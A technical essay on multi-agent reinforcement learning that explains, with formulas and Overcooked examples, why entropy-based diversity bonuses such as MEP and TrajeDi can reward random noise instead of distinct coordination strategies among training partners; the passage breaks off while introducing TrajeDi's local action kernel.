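# Why policy-entropy diversity bonuses can reward noise rather than distinct strategies

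## Training partners and the differences that matter between them

Zero-shot coordination is the problem of working with a new partner without practising together first. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several artificial agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, want agents that can do this, above all with people. They usually train an agent with a population of simulated partners. An agent that has met only one kind of partner tends to fail with the next, so designers often add a bonus that rewards the partners for varying. Two of the best-known bonuses are population entropy, from Maximum Entropy Population-based training (MEP), and trajectory divergence, from Trajectory Diversity (TrajeDi). Designers compute both from the probabilities with which the partners choose their actions, but partners can differ a good deal in those probabilities and still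 be interchangeable to a teammate.

### Why self-play fails with strangers

In self-play, an agent practises with a copy of itself. The method has produced superhuman players of competitive games such as chess, Go and poker. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) argue that wrong assumptions about the other player are safe in competition but harmful in cooperation, because an opponent's blunder can only raise the agent's score, while a teammate's unexpected move hurts both players. In their small worked example, an agent heads for a branch worth 8 points because it assumes its partner will choose well. When the partner doesn't, the agent gets 1 point, the worst result available.

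Partners can fail to coordinate even when neither makes a mistake. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers and earn 1 point if they pull the same one. One self-play run might settle on lever 4 and another on lever 7. Each pair scores 1 together, but a player from the first run scores 0 with a player from the second. Two strangers who cannot tell the levers apart can do no better than pick at random, for an expected score of 0.1. The paper then reduces the reward for one lever to 0.9. That lever now stands out, so strangers who reason alike should both pull it, but self-play will never choose it because the other levers are worth 1.

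"Always lever 4" is a convention. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) follows the philosopher David Lewis in defining a convention as an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem. A slightly narrower definition is more useful for judging diversity bonuses: a convention is one of several equally good ways to coordinate, and it works only if both partners follow it.

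Conventions can ruin play in much richer games. In Hanabi, a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and give each other a limited number of hints, Hu and colleagues tested agents trained with one self-play method in both self-play and cross-play, which pairs separately trained agents. The agents averaged 23.97 out of 25 points in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. One agent gave a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and another took the same hint to mean "play your second". The size of the drop depends on the set-up. The 2.52 comes from agents that differed in network architecture as well as random seed, which fixes a network's starting weights. Another self-play model, whose counterparts differed from it only in seed, scored 20.99 in cross-play but averaged just 9.15 with twenty members of a board game club.

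Hu and colleagues used "zero-shot coordination" to mean coordination between two players whose designers agreed beforehand only on a training method. Most later work uses the phrase for any first meeting between players, including one with a person who has never heard of the training method.

### Build a population, freeze it, train against it

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) presented the simplest form of the standard remedy, Fictitious Co-Play, in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They first train 32 agents independently by self-play, each from a different random seed. They keep three snapshots of each agent: before any learning, at half its final reward, and at the end of training. The different seeds are meant to produce different conventions, and the snapshots different levels of skill.

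In the second stage they freeze all these partners and train a new agent, the cooperator, with partners drawn at random from the pool. Because the frozen partners no longer learn, the cooperator has to do all the adapting. If the partners kept learning, they could adapt to the cooperator too, and the group could drift back into a shared private convention. Strouse and colleagues note that agents who train together for a common reward tend to end up playing alike.

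Write $J(\pi, \mu)$ for the expected return, the total reward over an episode, when policy $\pi$ plays with policy $\mu$. The best response to a partner $\mu$ is the policy that makes $J(\pi, \mu)$ as large as possible. With a population $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_K$ the cooperator maximises the average

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J(\pi, \mu_k),$$

which makes it a common best response to the population. Doing well on average may require the cooperator to watch the partner for a few steps and then change what it does.

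Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) still use this method in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They train self-play partners, keep early, middle and late snapshots, freeze them and train a cooperator against them, but across thousands of generated environments instead of one.

The cooperator's performance depends on which partners are in its training pool. When Strouse and colleagues removed the unfinished snapshots and kept only fully trained partners, the cooperator's score with a model of human play fell from 10.6 dishes per episode to 4.7, and its score with untrained partners fell from 8.6 to 1.0. Much of its performance therefore came from variation in the partners' skill. Independent training runs can also settle on different conventions, but nothing in their method makes them do so. A diversity bonus tries to encourage this variation by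 having each partner maximise its own return plus a weight $\alpha$ times a measure of how varied the population is. *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2021) measures this with the entropy of the population's average policy, and *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Lupu, Cui and colleagues, 2021) uses a generalised Jensen-Shannon divergence.

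### Overcooked

Most of the evidence about such bonuses comes from one test, a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* built by Carroll and colleagues. According to Zhang and colleagues, over 700 papers have since used it for zero-shot coordination. Two cooks share a kitchen laid out on a grid. At every time step, each cook takes one of six actions: up, down, left, right, stay, or interact, which picks up, puts down or serves depending on the tile the cook faces. The cooks put three onions into a pot, where they cook for 20 steps. One cook then puts the soup in a dish and carries it to the serving counter, which earns both players 20 points. An episode lasts 400 steps. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) spells out the rule that neither cook moves if both try to enter the same tile. The cooks therefore have to coordinate their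 movements as well as their cooking.

There are five standard kitchen layouts. Cramped Room puts both cooks in one small space. Asymmetric Advantages gives each cook a separate area, one better placed for onions and the other for serving. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can finish a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, the way round is long, so passing onions over the counter works better than carrying them. The fifth, Coordination Ring, is a loop of eight floor tiles around a single counter tile, with onions by the bottom-left corner and pots by the top-right. It is small enough to illustrate four kinds of difference between partners.

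The first difference is convention. A cook at the bottom-left corner with an onion can reach the pots in four steps either clockwise, by going up and then right, or anticlockwise, by going right and then up. Two cooks can follow each other round if they circulate in the same direction, but they meet head-on in a corridor one tile wide if they don't. Carroll and colleagues found that their self-play agents usually worked in only one direction for any given part of the task. People had no such preference, and agent and person would collide repeatedly until the person gave way.

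Partners also differ in how they split the work. One cook may only fetch onions, another may prefer to plate and serve, and a third may make whole soups alone. Two cooks who only fetch onions will leave finished soups sitting in the pots. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) measures this split by the share of all onions placed in pots that a given player placed and the share of all deliveries that the player made.

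Partners also differ in skill. A beginner may stand still for half the episode or wait with a dish beside an empty pot, and a good teammate takes over the neglected jobs. But if a partner does all the right things a little slowly, the teammate may not need to change anything.

The last kind of difference doesn't affect the teammate. Suppose two cooks have settled on passing onions across the central counter, with one on the onion side and one on the pot side. The onion cook, standing in the bottom-left corner, can press up, right, interact or right, up, interact. In both sequences the second press only turns the cook to face the counter, because counters block movement. Either way, the onion lands on the same tile after three steps, and the other cook picks it up as before. Sarkar and colleagues describe a similar case, in which two teams divide the work identically but walk different routes.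 Swapping a player between the teams doesn't lower the score.

When the clockwise cook and the "up, right, interact" cook each stand in the corner with an onion, both press up, so they look the same at that moment. Whether pressing up instead of right affects the partner depends on what follows and where the partner is. The partner's position mattered in a Cramped Room example from Carroll and colleagues. Their agents kept trying to deliver soup by going right and then down, even when a person blocked the top-right corner and a route one action longer (down, right, down) would have avoided the person.

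### The human proxy

Testing every agent with people is slow and expensive, so most experiments use a human proxy, a model trained to imitate recorded human play. Carroll and colleagues introduced the one that most Overcooked work has copied or reused. They collected between 12 and 17 usable games per layout, each played by a pair of online workers, and divided the games at random into two halves. They trained a small network on each half by behaviour cloning, a form of supervised learning in which the network learns to predict the action a person took from the state of the kitchen. They used one model as a training partner and held back the other, the proxy, for testing. The networks took 64 hand-picked features as input, mostly distances to things like the nearest onion or pot. Because the networks tended to get stuck, a fixed rule made them take a random action after three steps in one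 place.

When paired with the proxy, self-play agents struggled even to match a plain imitation of human play, while an agent trained with the other human model did far better. A study with 60 people found the same pattern, but weaker. The agent trained with the human model beat both agents trained without human data in three layouts and roughly tied with the better of them in the other two. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people narrowed the gap by learning the agent's habits during the game, which the proxy can't do.

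The proxy has other limits too. Carroll and colleagues threw out games with very low scores, so the weakest players are missing from the data. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the imitation models play well below an average person. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* plots games by the shares of cooking and delivery described earlier, and the imitation models' games don't cover the range of the human ones. A good score with the proxy is decent evidence that an agent can work with one fairly typical player who never adjusts, but much weaker evidence that it can work with the range of people it might meet.

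Carroll and colleagues also consider another explanation of their result, one that matters for diversity bonuses. Their human model acts more randomly than a self-play agent does, so training with it may have helped only because it exposed the cooperator to a wider range of situations, not because the model resembled people. They think this unlikely, since agents trained in a population failed in the same way as self-play agents, and so did planning agents, which can act sensibly from any state. The population result is weak evidence if agents who train together come to play alike, as Strouse and colleagues hold. Carroll and colleagues also leave open that training on a wide enough set of states might recover most of the loss.

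### Measuring randomness and difference

A policy $\pi$ assigns to each state $s$ a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ for every action $a$. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one episode. In Overcooked, it contains 400 joint moves. Because actions are sampled from these probabilities, one pair of policies can produce many trajectories, some more likely than others.

The entropy of a policy in a state measures how random its choice is there:

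$$H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\ln \pi(a).$$

With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats. For the cook in the corner of the ring, counting only the actions up and right, the entropy is 0 if the cook always goes up and 0.325 nats if it goes up nine times in ten. If the cook is equally likely to go either way, the entropy is $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats, which is the maximum for two actions. This quantity, called individual entropy, is computed from one policy alone, so it doesn't show whether that policy differs from any other.

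The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares two policies:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \mu) = \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical. Between the nine-in-ten cook and the coin-tossing cook it is 0.368 nats, but 0.511 with the roles swapped, so the order matters. It also has no upper limit, and is infinite if $\mu$ never takes an action that $\pi$ sometimes takes. Zhao and colleagues give this as a reason not to use it directly as a reward.

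The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) avoids both troubles. Average the policies into one, written $\bar\pi$, take the entropy of that average, and subtract the average of the individual entropies:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n) = H(\bar\pi) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(\pi_i).$$

Suppose one cook goes up nine times in ten and right otherwise, and the other does the reverse. Their average policy picks each direction half the time, so its entropy is 0.693. Each cook's own policy has entropy 0.325, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is the difference, 0.368. The JSD can't exceed $\ln 2$ for two policies or $\ln n$ for $n$ policies.

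| Cook A (up, right) | Cook B (up, right) | Entropy of A | Entropy of B | KL from A to B | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.325 | 0.693 | 0.368 | 0.102 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 1.758 | 0.368 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | infinite | 0.693 |

Two cooks who each choose between two actions by tossing a fair coin have the maximum entropy for two actions but zero JSD, while two cooks with opposite fixed habits have zero entropy and the maximum JSD. The formulas don't include reward, so every number in the table is the same whether up and right are the two directions round the ring, where a mismatch blocks the corridor, or the two ways of putting an onion on the counter, where a mismatch changes nothing for the partner.

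### Strategically distinct partners

The cooperator needs a population of strategically distinct partners, meaning that it must behave differently to do well with each. If one way of playing is a best response to two partners, they are not strategically distinct, however different they look on screen.

A clockwise and an anticlockwise cook pass this test, as do an onion-carrier and a server. A beginner and an expert pass when the beginner leaves jobs undone that the teammate should pick up. The two ways of putting an onion on the counter fail it. A single policy can handle both partners in a distinct pair, but it has to notice which one it has and change its behavior accordingly.

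In the ten-lever game, where each lever is worth 1 point, a partner that pulls levers uniformly at random is not strategically distinct from any other partner under this definition. Its entropy is $\ln 10$, about 2.3 nats, the maximum for ten actions. But every lever earns an expected 0.1 points with this partner, so every lever is a best response to it, including whichever lever is best with any other partner.

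Checking whether two partners are distinct is harder than defining distinctness. One test is to train a best response to each partner, swap the responses, and see whether the score drops. But a trained agent can also fail after a swap because it has landed in situations it never practised, even if they require no new behaviour. Lupu and colleagues treat this unfamiliarity as a central reason why self-play agents do badly with partners they haven't trained with. A low score after a swap may therefore exaggerate how distinct the partners are, though a high score is good evidence that they aren't distinct.

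It is easy to call training partners distinct without checking whether their differences matter to a teammate. Zhang and colleagues compared their self-play partners in one Counter Circuit situation, where the cook holds an onion just below the right-hand pot. Some partners preferred to move left, and others to move up or use the pot. Zhang and colleagues call these distinct conventions, and they may be, if moving left means that the cook is heading for the other pot and the teammate should plan around that. The action probabilities alone can't show this, because a harmless detour would produce the same split. Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) warn in *POPGEN* that a bonus for taking different paths can fill a population with varied motion but few strategies. In their example, two chefs take different paths through a kitchen, but both only carry onions. Population entropy and trajectory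 divergence are both calculated from action probabilities, and it remains unclear whether training partners to raise either one makes them strategically distinct.

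## What the population-entropy bonus pays for

Zhao and colleagues adapted the MEP bonus from a technique for training a single agent. In maximum entropy reinforcement learning, the agent's reward at each step includes the entropy of its own policy, so it maximises

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[R(s_t,a_t) + \alpha H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\right],$$

where $R$ is the task reward and $\alpha$ is the price of a nat of randomness. The agent keeps exploring instead of settling on the first thing that works, and it can hold on to several near-optimal ways of acting at once. Zhao and colleagues also credit the technique with making policies more robust. They wanted each training partner to have some of this randomness, and they wanted the partners to differ from one another as well.

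### From population diversity to population entropy

They wrote the two wishes down as one sum, which they call population diversity. For $n$ policies in a given state it is

$$\mathrm{PD} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} H(\pi_i) + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \pi_j).$$

The first term is the average individual entropy. The second is the average KL divergence over all ordered pairs of policies, including each policy paired with itself, which adds zero.

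MEP doesn't train on this sum. Zhao and colleagues object that the KL divergence has no upper limit, which may keep training from converging, and that the number of pairs grows with the square of the population size. With only five policies and six actions, the pairwise sums would take little computation, so the missing limit is probably the more serious problem.

Zhao and colleagues instead use population entropy, the entropy of the average policy, $\mathrm{PE} = H(\bar\pi)$. The computation it requires grows only linearly with the number of policies, and it can't exceed the logarithm of the number of actions. They prove that it is a lower bound on population diversity, $\mathrm{PD} \ge \mathrm{PE}$.

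A policy's entropy plus its KL divergence to a second policy equals their cross-entropy, $-\sum_a \pi_i(a)\ln\pi_j(a)$, so PD is the average cross-entropy over all pairs. By Jensen's inequality, the average of $\ln\pi_j(a)$ over $j$ is at most $\ln\bar\pi(a)$. Replacing that average with $\ln\bar\pi(a)$ therefore cannot increase the total, and the result is $H(\bar\pi)$, so PD is at least $H(\bar\pi)$.

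Raising a lower bound is a sensible way to raise a quantity that is awkward to optimise directly, but it matters where the bound is loose. Zhao and colleagues don't calculate the gap, though it follows from the same steps:

$$\mathrm{PD} - \mathrm{PE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar\pi \,\|\, \pi_j).$$

The bound is exact only when all the policies are identical, and it loosens as they become more different.

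In the corner of Coordination Ring, population diversity is 0.693 nats for the two coin-tossers and 1.204 for the two cooks with opposite nine-in-ten habits, so it clearly favors the pair that differs. Population entropy is 0.693 for both pairs. Both formulas count the average individual entropy in full, so population entropy is lower for the second pair only because its term for the difference between the cooks is smaller.

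Training on the original sum wouldn't have solved the problem of trivial differences, because the KL divergence doesn't distinguish them from useful ones either. Zhao and colleagues trained populations on the original sum for comparison, and the resulting cooperators scored lower with the human proxy than MEP's did.

### The reward for a single step

In the version of the paper published at the AAAI conference in 2023, Zhao and colleagues set out the training procedure. For each episode, the program picks one policy at random from the population and lets it play with a copy of itself. After an action $a$ in state $s$, the policy receives

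$$r = R(s,a) - \alpha \ln \bar\pi(a \mid s).$$

The bonus is large when the population rarely takes that action in that state. Suppose all five policies always press up in some state. The average policy then assigns probability 1 to up, so the bonus is zero. If one policy switches to always pressing right, the average probability of right becomes 0.2. Before weighting by $\alpha$, the policy that switched now receives 1.609 per visit and the other four receive 0.223 each. The average over all five policies is 0.500, which is the population entropy in that state.

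Averaging the bonus over the actions of one policy shows what earns it:

$$-\sum_a \pi_i(a)\ln\bar\pi(a) = H(\pi_i) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \bar\pi).$$

A policy can raise the right-hand side by acting more randomly or by moving away from the average. Now average both sides over all the policies. The left side becomes $H(\bar\pi)$, and the KL divergences from the average policy become the JSD:

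$$H(\bar\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i H(\pi_i) + \mathrm{JSD}(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n).$$

Population entropy is average individual entropy plus Jensen-Shannon divergence, as Zhao and colleagues prove in the preprint's appendix. They correctly conclude from this that the bonus encourages the policies to differ from each other and each one to explore. But the two terms have equal weight, so a nat of randomness within the policies raises the bonus as much as a nat of difference between them. The total alone doesn't show how much each term contributed.

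With six actions, five identical policies that all press buttons uniformly at random have a population entropy of $\ln 6$, or 1.792 nats, the highest possible value, even though their JSD is zero. Five policies that each always press a different button have a population entropy of $\ln 5$, or 1.609 nats, because one button is never pressed. The bonus is therefore larger for the identical policies than for the five that never choose the same action.

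The objective can produce agents with "mutually distinct strategies", as Zhao and colleagues write, but nothing in the formula requires distinct strategies. The task reward doesn't require them either, because each policy earns that reward only when paired with a copy of itself.

Other diversity methods subtract the noise. *Open-Ended Diverse Solution Discovery with Regulated Behavior Patterns for Cross-Domain Adaptation* (2022) shows that several of them can be written as maximising

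$$I(a;z \mid s) = H(a \mid s) - H(a \mid s,z),$$

where $z$ stands for which policy is acting. This is the mutual information between the policy and its action, in other words how much an observer who sees the action learns about which policy chose it. If all the policies are equally likely to be acting, $H(a \mid s)$ is the population entropy and $H(a \mid s,z)$ is the average individual entropy. Their difference is the JSD, and the five random clones score zero.

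A more direct objection comes from research on skill discovery, where a single network takes a "skill" as an extra input and should behave differently for each one. *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that entropy "is not a suitable quantity for skill diversity". In the method it analyses, each skill is a direction, and the agent is rewarded for moving the learned representation of its observations in that direction. If the network picks actions uniformly at random for every skill, the expected change is the same for all of them, and one change can't be the best possible for two different directions. The proof concerns randomness within each skill's policy, so it applies to the first term of the identity and not to the JSD. It doesn't rule out policies that are somewhat random but still differ between skills.

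### Actions with no effect

Some randomness is invisible to a teammate. When an empty-handed cook faces an empty counter while the soup cooks, three of its actions change nothing. It can stay put, interact when there is nothing to pick up or put down, or press towards the counter, which it already faces and can't walk through. A policy that chooses among these three actions at random has an entropy of $\ln 3$, or 1.099 nats, but its teammate sees a cook standing still. Unlike the five random clones, this cook never moves, yet it receives 61 percent of the maximum bonus.

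*Diversity is All You Need* (2018), a skill-discovery paper that Zhao and colleagues cite as an influence, deals with this by distinguishing skills by the states they reach rather than the actions they take, because an outside observer can't see actions that don't affect the environment. Its objective is to maximise the mutual information between skills and states, plus the entropy of all the skills' actions taken together (MEP's population entropy), minus the mutual information between skills and actions in a given state (the JSD). Subtracting the JSD from the population entropy leaves the average individual entropy, so this method explicitly rewards noise within each skill.

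But the noisy skills must also be distinguishable by the states they reach. According to *Diversity is All You Need*, a very random skill can stay recognisable only if it operates far from the others, because otherwise its random actions would carry it into states where an observer couldn't tell the skills apart. The noise therefore pushes the skills apart. MEP keeps the entropy of the combined actions but has no term for the states that each policy reaches. Only the task reward limits the noise in its objective, and that reward is the same whichever of the three useless buttons the waiting cook presses.

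### Two conventions with four variants each

An invented game shows how the bonus treats conventions. Two players each choose one of eight actions at the same time. Four actions are variants of convention A, and four are variants of convention B. Both players earn 1 point if they choose the same convention, whichever variants they pick. The conventions could be the two directions round the ring, and the variants could be harmless differences such as the order of two button presses. The population has two policies, and each plays with its own copy, as in MEP. All the values in the table are calculated from the formulas, not measured in an experiment.

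| Population | Average individual entropy | JSD | Population entropy | Self-play reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) One policy always plays the same A action, the other the same B action | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1 |
| (b) Both play A, each choosing uniformly among its four variants | 1.386 | 0 | 1.386 | 1 |
| (c) Both play A, each with a different fixed variant | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1 |
| (d) One plays A and the other B, each choosing uniformly among four variants | 1.386 | 0.693 | 2.079 | 1 |
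| (e) Both choose uniformly among all eight actions | 2.079 | 0 | 2.079 | 0.5 |

Population (d) is the best of these for MEP, with the highest possible entropy and full task reward, and it contains both conventions. So the bonus does not penalise distinct conventions. With the noise held fixed, splitting the two policies between A and B adds 0.693 nats, and a population chosen directly to maximise MEP's objective would contain both.

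However, the bonus rewards noise more than it rewards a second convention. Spreading each policy over four interchangeable variants adds 1.386 nats, twice what the second convention adds, so (b) gets twice the bonus of (a) even though (a) is a much better training set. A cooperator trained with the two noisy A players can learn to always play A, and it will then score nothing with a new partner who plays B. A cooperator trained with (a) has met both conventions and, if the game lasts several rounds, has a reason to watch what its partner does.

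Without noise, the bonus is the same for a new variant as for a new convention, which is why (a) and (c) tie. This also holds for the single-step reward. If four policies in a population of five always play the same A action, the fifth receives 1.609 whether it always plays another A action or always plays a B action. Its self-play reward is 1 in both cases.

Populations (d) and (e) also tie, even though the policies in (e) are identical and match their own copies only half the time. The task reward separates (d) from (e), but it can't separate (a), (b), (c) and (d) from one another because all four earn the full point.

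How much the bonus rewards noise relative to distinct conventions depends on how many harmless variants the game has. With $k$ conventions of $m$ variants each, and one policy per convention, the highest population entropy is $\ln k + \ln m$. If each convention had only two variants, (a) and (b) would tie at 0.693 nats. With twenty variants, noise would add 3.0 nats, while the second convention would still add only 0.693. The table compares finished populations, and which of them training reaches also depends on how the task reward affects the policies during training.

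### Scoring policies in states they never visit

The invented game lasts one step, so both policies always face the same choice. In a kitchen, different policies lead to different situations. For example, two cooks who carry onions clockwise round the ring may both be in the top corridor holding onions, which never happens when cooks pass onions over the central counter.

When a carrying policy acts in that corridor, the program evaluates all five networks in that state to compute the average policy. A passing policy has not been trained there, so its network's six action probabilities reflect whatever carries over from other states. Suppose the carrying policy always presses right, while the other four never visit the state and happen to spread their probability evenly over the six actions. The average probability of right is then one third, and the carrying policy receives a bonus of 1.099.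 If the other four networks happen to put all their probability on right, it receives nothing. The carrying policy behaves the same way in both cases, and teammates never see the other four act in that state.

The bonus can still encourage useful diversity. Networks that haven't been trained on a state may well disagree with a policy that has, so the bonus could reward a policy for visiting states the others don't, which can be a real difference in strategy. But the size of the bonus would still depend partly on the outputs of networks that weren't trained on those states.

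The objective that Zhao and colleagues write down also differs from their procedure. The objective draws states and actions from the average policy, which, taken literally, means choosing one of the five policies afresh at every step. With a clockwise and an anticlockwise policy in the population, the cook would keep turning back. The procedure instead keeps one policy for the whole episode. This is more sensible, but the program then measures the average policy's entropy along routes that the average policy might never take.

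### The entropies that MEP produced

Zhao and colleagues trained populations with eight bonus weights and recorded each population's entropy when its reward was highest during training. The table shows the entropy in nats for five of the weights, with the self-play score from the preprint's appendix in brackets.

| Weight $\alpha$ | Cramped Room | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring | Forced Coordination | Counter Circuit |
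|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.971 (196.8) | 1.120 (164.1) | 0.878 (183.4) | 0.970 (149.4) | 0.988 (129.0) |
| 0.01 | 1.057 (183.7) | 1.139 (151.8) | 0.840 (167.8) | 1.079 (151.2) | 1.151 (136.5) |
| 0.03 | 1.134 (154.0) | 1.203 (138.7) | 1.028 (153.6) | 0.957 (133.6) | 1.715 (0.13) |
| 0.04 | 1.194 (137.0) | 1.353 (135.0) | 1.122 (125.7) | 1.460 (81.0) | 1.791 (0) |
| 0.05 | 1.127 (137.1) | 1.364 (118.4) | 0.996 (129.6) | 1.703 (24.5) | 1.791 (0) |

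Zhao and colleagues conclude that the bonus raises population entropy, which it clearly does at the larger weights. But they used a weight of 0.01 in every layout except Forced Coordination, where it was 0.04. At 0.01, entropy changes little. It rises from 0.988 to 1.151 in Counter Circuit and by less than 0.1 in Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, and falls from 0.878 to 0.840 in Coordination Ring. Across the three smallest positive weights (0.001, 0.005 and 0.01), six of the fifteen entropies are lower than without the bonus. The published tables give one number per setting and no margin of error, so it is hard to tell the effect of a weight of 0.01 from ordinary variation between training runs.

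The small change is less surprising given the size of the bonus. At a weight of 0.01, a player receives about 0.018 more points per step in a population with maximum entropy than in one with none. Over 400 steps that comes to about 7 points, roughly a third of the reward for one soup. This estimate uses the published formula as written and ignores the discounting of later rewards.

The bonus may still have had an effect at 0.01. A population can change while its average entropy stays about the same, for instance if noise goes down while differences go up. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, cooperators did better with the human proxy when their partners had trained with the bonus, but we can't tell why from the entropies.

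At the other end of the table, the Counter Circuit population with a weight of 0.04 has an entropy of 1.791, against a ceiling of 1.792. Five policies can't have a JSD above $\ln 5$, or 1.609, so at least 0.18 nats of this entropy must be individual noise. The minimum is higher still because the average policy is nearly uniform. If it were exactly uniform, each action would have an average probability of one sixth, so none of the five policies could take any action more than five sixths of the time. Each policy would then have an entropy of at least 0.45 nats. For an average as close to uniform as this one, the minimum is still about 0.4. These bounds follow from the published figures, but Zhao and colleagues don't report them.

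The real amount of noise is probably much larger, because this population scored zero. Zhao and colleagues note that nearly all actions have about the same probability at the start of training, and that entropy falls as a policy learns. A new population therefore starts near maximum entropy because of noise, before its policies have learned to do anything differently. The simplest explanation for an entropy of 1.791 and a score of zero is that these policies never got much beyond that starting point.

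A better result was available even under MEP's own objective. Without the bonus, the Counter Circuit population earned 129 points per episode. At a weight of 0.04, the largest possible bonus is worth about 29 points to one player, by the same rough estimate. A population that cooked soup and earned no bonus would therefore have done better than one that earned the full bonus and cooked no soup. But random play collects the bonus from the first step, while a soup needs a long sequence of correct moves, and the agents apparently never found enough of those sequences in training.

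The weight that Zhao and colleagues used in Forced Coordination raised the entropy from 0.970 to 1.460 and cut the self-play score from 149.4 to 81.0. An entropy of 1.460 is below $\ln 5$, so it could consist entirely of differences between the five policies. It could also be entirely noise. The same uncertainty applies to all the populations trained with a weight of 0.01. The paper does not report the split between noise and difference, which would have been easy to calculate because the program already evaluates all five policies to compute the bonus. The average of their individual entropies is the noise, and subtracting it from the population entropy gives the JSD, which measures the difference.

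Even that split would describe only part of the cooperator's training pool. Zhao and colleagues include each policy's best version along with beginner and mid-training snapshots, much as Strouse and colleagues did, for a total of fifteen partners. These partners would vary in skill even if the bonus had no effect.

### What the trained partners look like

The most direct evidence about the partners themselves is a twenty-second video clip that Zhao and colleagues describe. It shows five pairs trained without the bonus and five trained with it, each policy playing with its own copy. Without the bonus, the two cooks in a pair mostly move in step, and the five pairs follow similar routines. One cook passes onions and the other fills the pot, then the first passes a plate and the second delivers the soup.

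If these pairs come from the same populations as the table, they suggest that a population can have about a nat of entropy while all its members do the same jobs in much the same order. Populations trained without the bonus had between 0.88 and 1.12 nats, around half the ceiling or more.

With the bonus, the cooks are less synchronised and their routines less predictable. In the second pair, one cook throws an onion "into a random spot" or passes two plates in a row. In the fifth, one cook "behaves in a highly unexpected way". The preprint summarises this as more diverse behaviour and more "stochasticity", or randomness. The AAAI version keeps the examples but not the summary.

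The two plates are the best candidate for a strategic difference. If a cook reliably sends plates early, the teammate needs to put them aside or fetch the onions. If the cook only does it now and then, it is a mistake that the teammate has to work around. We can't tell from the description which is the case. An onion that lands somewhere different each time is more clearly noise. The teammate may have to go and pick it up, but has no habit to learn from it. Zhao and colleagues don't mention any pair that divided the cooking and serving differently from the others or consistently took another route, which are the differences the word "strategies" would suggest, though a twenty-second clip could easily miss them.

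## What the trajectory-divergence bonus pays for

Population entropy counts both the noise within each policy and the differences between policies. TrajeDi rewards only the differences, and it can measure them over a whole episode as well as action by action. Lupu and colleagues based it on trajectories because in games with hidden information a player has to act on everything it has seen so far, not just on the current state.

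### One loss for the partners and the cooperator

MEP and Fictitious Co-Play train the partners, freeze them and only then train the cooperator. TrajeDi trains everyone together. With $n$ partners and a cooperator, written BR for "best response", training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(J(\mathrm{BR},\pi_i)+J(\pi_i,\pi_i)\big)+J(\mathrm{BR},\mathrm{BR})+\alpha\,\mathrm{JSD}_\gamma(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)\right].$$

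Raising any term inside the brackets lowers the loss. $J(\pi_i,\pi_i)$ is a partner's score with a copy of itself, as in MEP, and $J(\mathrm{BR},\pi_i)$ is the cooperator's score with that partner. $J(\mathrm{BR},\mathrm{BR})$ is the cooperator's score with a copy of itself, included because the original definition of zero-shot coordination pairs the cooperator with an agent that someone else trained by the same method. The last term is the diversity bonus, weighted by $\alpha$.

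The score $J(\mathrm{BR},\pi_i)$ depends on both players, so the loss as written also trains each partner to be easy for the cooperator to play with. MEP does not give its partners this incentive, and the difference matters a good deal.

### The local action kernel

The probability of a trajectory $\tau$ depends on how the environment responds to moves and on how the policy chooses them. Write $\pi(\tau)$ for the policy's part, the product of the probabilities it gives to all the actions in the trajectory. The environment's part is the same for every policy, so it cancels when we compare them. The JSD over trajectories is

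$$\mathrm{JSD} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_i}\left[\ln\frac{\pi_i(\tau)}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_j \pi_j(\tau)}\right].$$

The trajectory-divergence bonus measures how much more likely a policy was to choose the exact actions it took in an episode than the population was on average.

Lupu and colleagues make this adjustable by replacing $\pi_i(\tau)$ with what they call a local action kernel, centred on a time step $t$:

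$$\delta_{i,t}(\tau)=\prod_{t'}\pi_i(a_{t'}\mid s_{t'})^{\gamma^{|t-t'|}}.$$

The exponent is 1 for the action at step $t$ and shrinks for actions further away. A probability raised to a power near zero is close to 1, so distant actions drop out of the product. With $\gamma=0.9$, for instance, an action ten steps away has an exponent of 0.35. The bonus compares each policy's kernel with the population's average kernel and averages the result over all the time steps:

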